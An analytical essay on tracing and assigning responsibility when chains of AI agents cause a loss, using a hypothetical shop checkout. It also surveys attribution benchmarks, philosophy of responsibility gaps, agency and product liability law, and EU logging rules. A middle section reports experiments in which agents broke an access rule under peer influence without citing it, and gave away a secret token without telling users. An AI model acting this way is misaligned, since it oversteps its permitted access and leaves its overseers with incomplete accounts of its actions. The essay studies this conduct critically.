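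Jiang and colleagues also define the task more broadly, so that the answer can be a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of mistake. For the two requests to turn on the cache, the list could include both the deployment agent and the campaign agent, instead of only the one that made a single decisive error. However, the 81.01% and 63.29% figures are for runs with one labelled agent and one labelled step. In a separate test of identifying faulty agents and types of mistake, the researchers report a gain of at least 14.73 points in F1 for the types. Such a list also doesn't show how the faults combine, such as whether each request was enough by itself to turn on the cache or both were needed.

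Only a small part of this evidence concerns software. Who&When uses general questions and web research. In TraceElephant, 44 of the 220 failures come from software tasks. All 44 were produced by SWE-agent, a single-agent system, so none could involve a clash between two agents' changes. For these failures, the "agent" score measures whether the fault was traced to the right function, such as planning or tool use. The best step score was 34.1% (15 of 44).

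Of the 790 tasks in Jiang and colleagues' results, 127 appear to involve code. Their model found the right agent in 85.04% of these but the right step in only 52.76%, its lowest step score for any type of task. Most of the other methods they tested found the right step in less than 13%. Even for these tasks, Jiang and colleagues assume that one step was wrong, whereas each coder in the shop wrote a change that worked until it was combined with the other coder's.

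### Influence missing from an agent's explanation

An investigator could ask the deployment agent why it turned on the cache, but an experiment by the security company Check Point suggests that the answer may leave out an important cause. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, an article on a Japanese technology site, dates the results to 12 October 2026. Viljami Laurmaa, a research engineer at Check Point, explains in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that the Hugging Face break-in prompted the work. One of the agents involved had written that the task was impossible and that its peers were already breaking the limits.

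Check Point put one AI agent in a finance team and forbade it to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that needed a file from that folder, so the only way to comply was to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with messages from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so they could change one thing at a time and run each version hundreds of times.

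The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for opening the folder. It did so in 33% of runs without any such argument, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that a quick look would do less harm than leaving the work blocked, and 17% when one of them asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

The agent broke the rule more often when teammates first agreed to follow it, then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the file. The teammates gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to open the file. In the main experiment, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did, and 98% when eight did.

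The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its mind, and never cited a teammate's behaviour as its reason. In about 90% of these cases, it opened the file without explanation. In the others, it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied.

The experiment shows that teammates influenced the agent overall, but it can't show whether they caused a particular violation. In 100 runs where eight teammates change their minds, the agent breaks the rule in 98, and would have broken it in about 44 without their example. At least 54 of the 98 violations therefore depended on that example. At most 56 did, because the agent would have obeyed in only 56 runs without it. So the teammates made the difference in roughly 55–57% of the violations, but nothing in the agent's own explanation identifies which ones.

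The figures deserve some caution. Check Point sells software for controlling agents, and Laurmaa ends by recommending it. The company tested one unnamed model in one scenario, adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Such an agent is probably easier to sway than one that consistently asks for help. The teammates were scripts, although Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were just as influential. @IT notes that other models and workplaces may not produce a rate near 98%.

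Agents were somewhat more forthcoming in a test by the research company AE Studio. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a token secret, and that a forum of other agents offered the solution in exchange for the token. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Models differed widely, and GPT-6.1 Sol refused to give up the token in all 50 of its trials. A log could also confirm that an agent gave up the token, but an ordinary log of actions doesn't show why an agent acted, which is what Check Point's agent left out.

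Laurmaa recommends keeping every message that an agent received before it acted, in the original order. Suppose the deployment agent had read a board where other agents first promised to leave unfinished features alone and then reported turning them on. Its own log might contain only "Price cache enabled", so the shop would need to check the board to suspect any influence. To test this, the shop could run the deployment agent many times with those messages and many times without them, and compare how often it turns on the cache.

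## Who is responsible for the result

Knowing which step caused a loss doesn't settle who should pay for it. Suppose the price cache stayed on for a weekend and 1,000 visitors paid 100 dollars for a product that cost 108, so the shop lost 8,000 dollars. Even if everyone agreed that the deployment agent caused the loss by turning on the cache, the shop couldn't recover the money from that agent.

"Responsible" has several meanings. People are causally responsible for a loss if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and legally responsible, or liable, if the law makes them bear the cost. They are accountable if they have a duty to explain what happened and answer for any breach of the rules.

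Any of these kinds of responsibility can exist without the others. The currency coder's change helped cause the loss, but few people would criticize it. An employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake. Even if the shop's head of engineering was on holiday when a fault arose, she may owe the owner an explanation.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm before it happens. In the shop, this duty would fall on whoever should have arranged a test of the cache with two currencies. The paper argues that AI can weaken each kind of responsibility separately. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, even if the diagnosis is correct and no one is to blame for anything.

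### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would do things for which nobody could justly take the blame. Applied to a chain of AI agents, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The person at the start of a long delegation chain neither controls the last step nor can foresee it.
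3. The agents themselves can't bear responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible.

The conclusion follows only if the companies that make and run the agents also couldn't control or foresee what the agents did. Matthias argues this for manufacturers. Normally, a machine's manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. If someone using a candle burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building and one day makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour. Because the elevator has changed its own settings since it was installed, the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay.

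Coding agents usually run on models that don't change while they work, so they aren't learning machines in this sense. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a responsibility gap can also arise without learning, in any system that involves enough people and machines. In their example, a driver uses a car manufacturer's automated system, which contains software from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from other drivers. After a crash, each may have a good excuse. The checkout has a similar structure.

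If responsibility requires control and foresight, the foresight need not cover every detail. A user who lets agents change a live shop can predict that some prices may go wrong, even though they can't predict that a cache will leave out the currency. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning. He treats this as separate from responsibility for what an elevator did on a particular day, and adds that there may have been no safer elevator to sell. The shop, by contrast, had the safer option of leaving the cache off until someone had tested it with dollars.

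Robert Sparrow gives a stronger reply in *Killer Robots* (2007), which concerns autonomous weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for where they land. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. He also compares the weapon's programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison works poorly for the deployment agent, because its company can still inspect, restrict or switch it off.

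The person who makes the original request often lacks control over the last step. Someone who asks for a faster checkout, for example, can't check every handover between agents. But they may lack control because of a choice they made, such as giving an agent a credential for the live shop, and people who knowingly give up control can't fully excuse themselves by saying they had none.

Sparrow also argues that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. A company can't suffer either, but the law can still make it pay damages because companies, unlike AI agents, own property and can be sued.

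In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap, arguing that people's ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include technology. The shop could, for instance, ask the deployment agent for its reasons, correct it and limit what it may do. These responses might well prevent another loss, but they wouldn't recover the 8,000 dollars. The reasons an agent gives may also be unreliable, since the agent in Check Point's experiment never mentioned the teammates who had influenced it.

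Victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician isn't to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more broadly that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap in blame, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

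Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims may find it harder to get compensation. They also think new laws or better explanations from AI systems would solve only part of the problem. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, to fit human reasons and abilities.

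The argument for a gap in responsibility is weak in the checkout case. Programmers have long known that a cache can go wrong when its contents start to depend on something new, so the company behind the planning agent could have foreseen this type of mistake. It also chose how its agents would review each other's work. The argument is more convincing for an unusual failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

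### Many hands and the nearest human

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, several people may each deserve some of it.

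In the shop, the user made a vague request, and a manager gave the deployment agent access to live settings. An engineer at the planning agent's company released a reviewing agent that didn't test changes together, and a product manager at the other company let its agent turn on features without a trial. Any of the four could have prevented the loss, and each can blame the other three. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed and known. He rejected the two easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

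Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) examines how hard it is to assign responsibility for computer failures when many people contributed to the system. It also describes three other obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. An AI agent is especially easy to blame because it can write a fluent apology, as if it were the one responsible.

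Blame can also fall on one person who doesn't deserve it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having little control over the system, and that this protects the system's reputation.

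Suppose the user's phone had shown "Turn on the price cache?" at midnight and the user had tapped yes. The log would contain a human approval, and both companies could point to it. But the message would not have mentioned currencies, and the user would have had no practical way to discover the fault. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability. It is fair to blame a person for approving a change only if they had the information and time to refuse.

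### Accepting liability or stopping

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. When C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B tries to recover it from C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C. B must also check C's work and give A a signed confirmation that it did so.

In a long chain, this could leave a user with a claim against an agent that can't pay, or with nobody to claim from. The researchers therefore suggest liability firebreaks, which are points agreed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In the shop, the natural place for a firebreak is the handover from the planning agent to another company's deployment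 agent.

They want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a financial trade. It can be hard to classify an action this way, as with the cache. Turning it off takes a second, but asking 1,000 customers for another 8 dollars each would be slow and embarrassing, and many wouldn't pay.

The planning agent has no money and can't be sued, so if it writes "I accept liability for all later steps," that promise matters only if it binds a person or company. The company would have to authorise its agent to make such promises or agree to the terms itself beforehand, and it would need enough money or insurance to cover the liability. If the firebreak were between two agents of the same company, that company would pay either way.

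The researchers also propose a stake, money that the agent receiving a task deposits with a neutral party before it starts. The other side can challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching sum, and if software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. This avoids having to collect payment from an agent afterward, but someone still has to supply the money, and the stake limits what the shop can recover. A stake of 500 dollars would cover 62 of the 1,000 orders. If the period for challenges ended on Saturday and the shop noticed the loss on Monday, the stake would already have been released, and the only penalty would be a lower reputation score.

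Full liability would also affect the price of such services. Suppose one deployment in 5,000 causes a loss of 8,000 dollars. The average loss is then 1.60 dollars per deployment, so a company that charges 1 dollar would lose money by accepting liability. It would have to raise its price, test more carefully, or avoid liability by stopping to ask the user for approval. If it asks too often, users will approve requests without reading them, and the firebreak will create a moral crumple zone, in which users are blamed for results they had little control over.

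### Calculating shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to make responsibility something that people can calculate. They start with each party's causal contribution:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is a person or company, ω is the harm, and τ is what the agents did. τ₋ₚ is what would have happened without p's relevant decisions. A party's share of responsibility, ρ, is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed party in its position would have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. A company therefore can't reduce its share by avoiding information. The shares must add up to 1. Any share the individual parties don't bear goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes, but didn't.

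Suppose the loss couldn't have happened without the planning agent's company, and there was a 40% chance that someone else would have turned on the cache that weekend. The planning agent's company then has a κ of 1, and the deployment agent's company has a κ of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If both companies could have foreseen the loss and institutions bear nothing, the planning agent's company bears 62.5% of the loss and the deployment agent's company bears 37.5%.

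But the formulas also allow the companies to bear 50% and 30%, with 20% left for institutions. Institutions bear whatever the companies don't, and the definitions don't specify the companies' total share. The foreseeability test is also all or nothing, so if the deployment agent's company could not have foreseen the loss, it bears none of it, however large its contribution.

Like the simple test for a decisive error, the measure fails when two agents separately ask to turn the cache on. If different companies own the agents, each company has a κ of 0, but if one company owns both, its κ is 1. A company's responsibility then depends on who owns the agents, even though the agents do the same things in both cases.

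Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly. Their example comes from WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites. A monitoring program, trained on earlier runs, watches for patterns that tend to precede failure. It flagged an unsuitable search about a quarter of the way through the run, with a risk score of 0.510, and a switch to Google at about 40%, with a score of 0.434.

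The researchers attribute the search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who hadn't specified what it should retrieve. They attribute the switch to the platform's operator, who hadn't restricted where the agent could go. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing the combination, and almost none to the user. They don't calculate shares of responsibility, because that would require weighting considerations such as professional standards and regulation.

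The figures summarise hundreds of partial runs, so the example is closer to a typical pattern than to a single incident. People, not the monitor, judged that the search caused the failure and that the skill's developer had a duty to prevent it. Hu and colleagues overstate the case when they call explicit provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility. Courts often decide cases on incomplete records, and the law can make a company pay without proof of exactly what went wrong.

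### Agency law and sub-agents

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American agency law that isn't a statute but that courts often follow. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The cache coder therefore can't be a legal agent, but the companies can.

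The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the job the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the planning agent's company was the shop's legal agent and had appointed the deployment agent's company as a subagent, the shop could hold the planning agent's company responsible for the cache being turned on.

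If the deployment agent's company instead turned on the cache under its own contract with the shop, it would be responsible to the shop directly, and the planning agent's company would not be responsible under this rule. Who owes the shop money could therefore depend on the record of which delegation the deployment agent was using. To hold the planning agent's company responsible, the shop would also have to show that the company had agreed to act on the shop's behalf and under the shop's control. A company that only sells software subscriptions may not have agreed to that.

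The law also generally treats what an agent knows about its duties as known to the principal in dealings with outsiders (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The planning agent had both coders' assignments in its context. Applying this rule to software would currently be a considerable extension, but if courts did so, the shop could hardly tell a customer that it had no way of knowing about the two changes.

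### Product liability and missing records

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Srinivasan, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, considers how this would apply to agents from several companies. Under the component parts doctrine, courts distinguish the maker of a part from whoever assembles the finished product. She points out that the doctrine assumes fixed parts, but one agent may choose another in the middle of a job. A court would have to decide whether the planning agent's developer had "assembled" a product that included the deployment agent, even though no one at that developer had chosen it.

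The shop probably couldn't claim under product liability law anyway. In the United States, that law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software but allows only individuals, not businesses, to claim compensation. These rules would matter far more if the agents had changed something that could injure a person, such as the settings of an insulin pump.

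Srinivasan considers proof the central problem. When several companies contribute to a harm, a court needs to know what each one did. She argues that this is nearly impossible for a claimant to prove without a record of the instructions and data that passed between agents.

This is true of handovers between companies, but less so of handovers within one. If encryption hides what the planning agent told the cache coder, the shop may not need to know which of the two made the mistake, since both belong to the same company. The missing log entry for the handover to the deployment agent is a bigger problem for the shop.

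Srinivasan also argues that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if it authorised that specific act. The American Law Institute's text is broader, covering any act that was part of assigned work or of conduct under the employer's control. The greater obstacle to applying this rule to AI agents is that software isn't an employee. Srinivasan describes OpenTelemetry as essentially the infrastructure that liability analysis needs, but this is too optimistic because its conventions have no field for who delegated the work.

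She recommends that regulators require a record of every handover and an identity standard that links each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to state how companies share liability, and lists three options. Suppose a court finds the planning agent's company 60% at fault for the 8,000 dollars, the deployment agent's company 20% and the shop 20%.

| Rule | What the shop can recover |
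|---|---|
| Proportional fault | 4,800 dollars from the planning agent's company and 1,600 from the other |
| Joint and several liability | Up to the full 6,400 dollars from either company, which can then claim the other's part from it |
| Presumption against the lead agent's developer | Depends on whether the planning agent's company can show that someone else was mainly at fault |

If the deployment agent's company went bankrupt, the shop would recover $4,800 under proportional fault and $6,400 under joint and several liability. A presumption would help most when records are missing, because their absence would hurt the planning agent's company and give it a reason to keep better records.

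### California's rule on autonomous AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The law denies this defence to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact, but under this wording they all do. The law does leave open how to divide the cost between them.

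The bill is simple, but its power is more limited than its author suggested in calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant still needs some other legal ground, such as the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which the California Legislature (2025) sets out in its analysis of the bill.

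Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The deployment agent's company couldn't claim in its defence that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that this cache would change prices. Defendants can thus raise the responsibility gap in court as a dispute about foreseeability, which a judge or jury would decide on the evidence.

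### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires event logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page from April 2026. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The same minimum applies to the deployer, which uses the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page from May 2026.

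In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

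An agent that speeds up a shop's checkout doesn't normally fall into either group, so the Act wouldn't require the shop or the two companies to keep these logs, even after 2027. Even for a program that screens job applicants, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of which agent edited its code or who gave the instruction. Keeping the logs for six months may also not be enough, because a fault can stay hidden for longer.

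### Who would answer for the checkout

The shop bears the 8,000 dollar loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. Its contracts will probably matter more than any general rule. Software companies often limit their liability to what a customer has paid over the past year, so if the shop pays the planning agent's company 200 dollars a month, it might recover at most 2,400 dollars.

Customers are in a different position because they have no contract with either company. Euro visitors who were overcharged because of the cache could ask the shop for a refund without finding out which agent was at fault. The shop couldn't use a firebreak to refuse them, since an agreement between companies doesn't take away a customer's rights.

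The user deserves little blame for asking for a faster checkout. They would deserve more if they had read the warning "Keep the price cache off until someone has tested it with dollars" and approved turning it on anyway. Even then, customers would normally claim against the shop, which is responsible for what its employees do at work.

The case against the planning agent's company is stronger. Its agents wrote and approved both changes, and its planning agent had the information needed to notice the conflict. The company could reply that the shop should have tested the cache before using it with real customers, and a court might well reduce the shop's compensation for that reason. The company may also be the only one that can read what its agents told each other, so it has the most to explain, whatever share it pays.

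The responsibility of the deployment agent's company depends largely on what it agreed to do. If its contract was to turn on features that the shop had approved, it could reasonably rely on that approval. This defence would be much weaker if the company had promised to test the features first, or if its agent had read the warning about dollars and ignored it.

The developer of the underlying model is the hardest to hold liable. The shop would have to show that the model was defective, but the same model might have written a correct cache if the instruction had mentioned currencies. If the developer also sells the agents, as OpenAI does with Codex, it would have designed how they delegate and review work, so the case against the planning agent's company would apply to it too.
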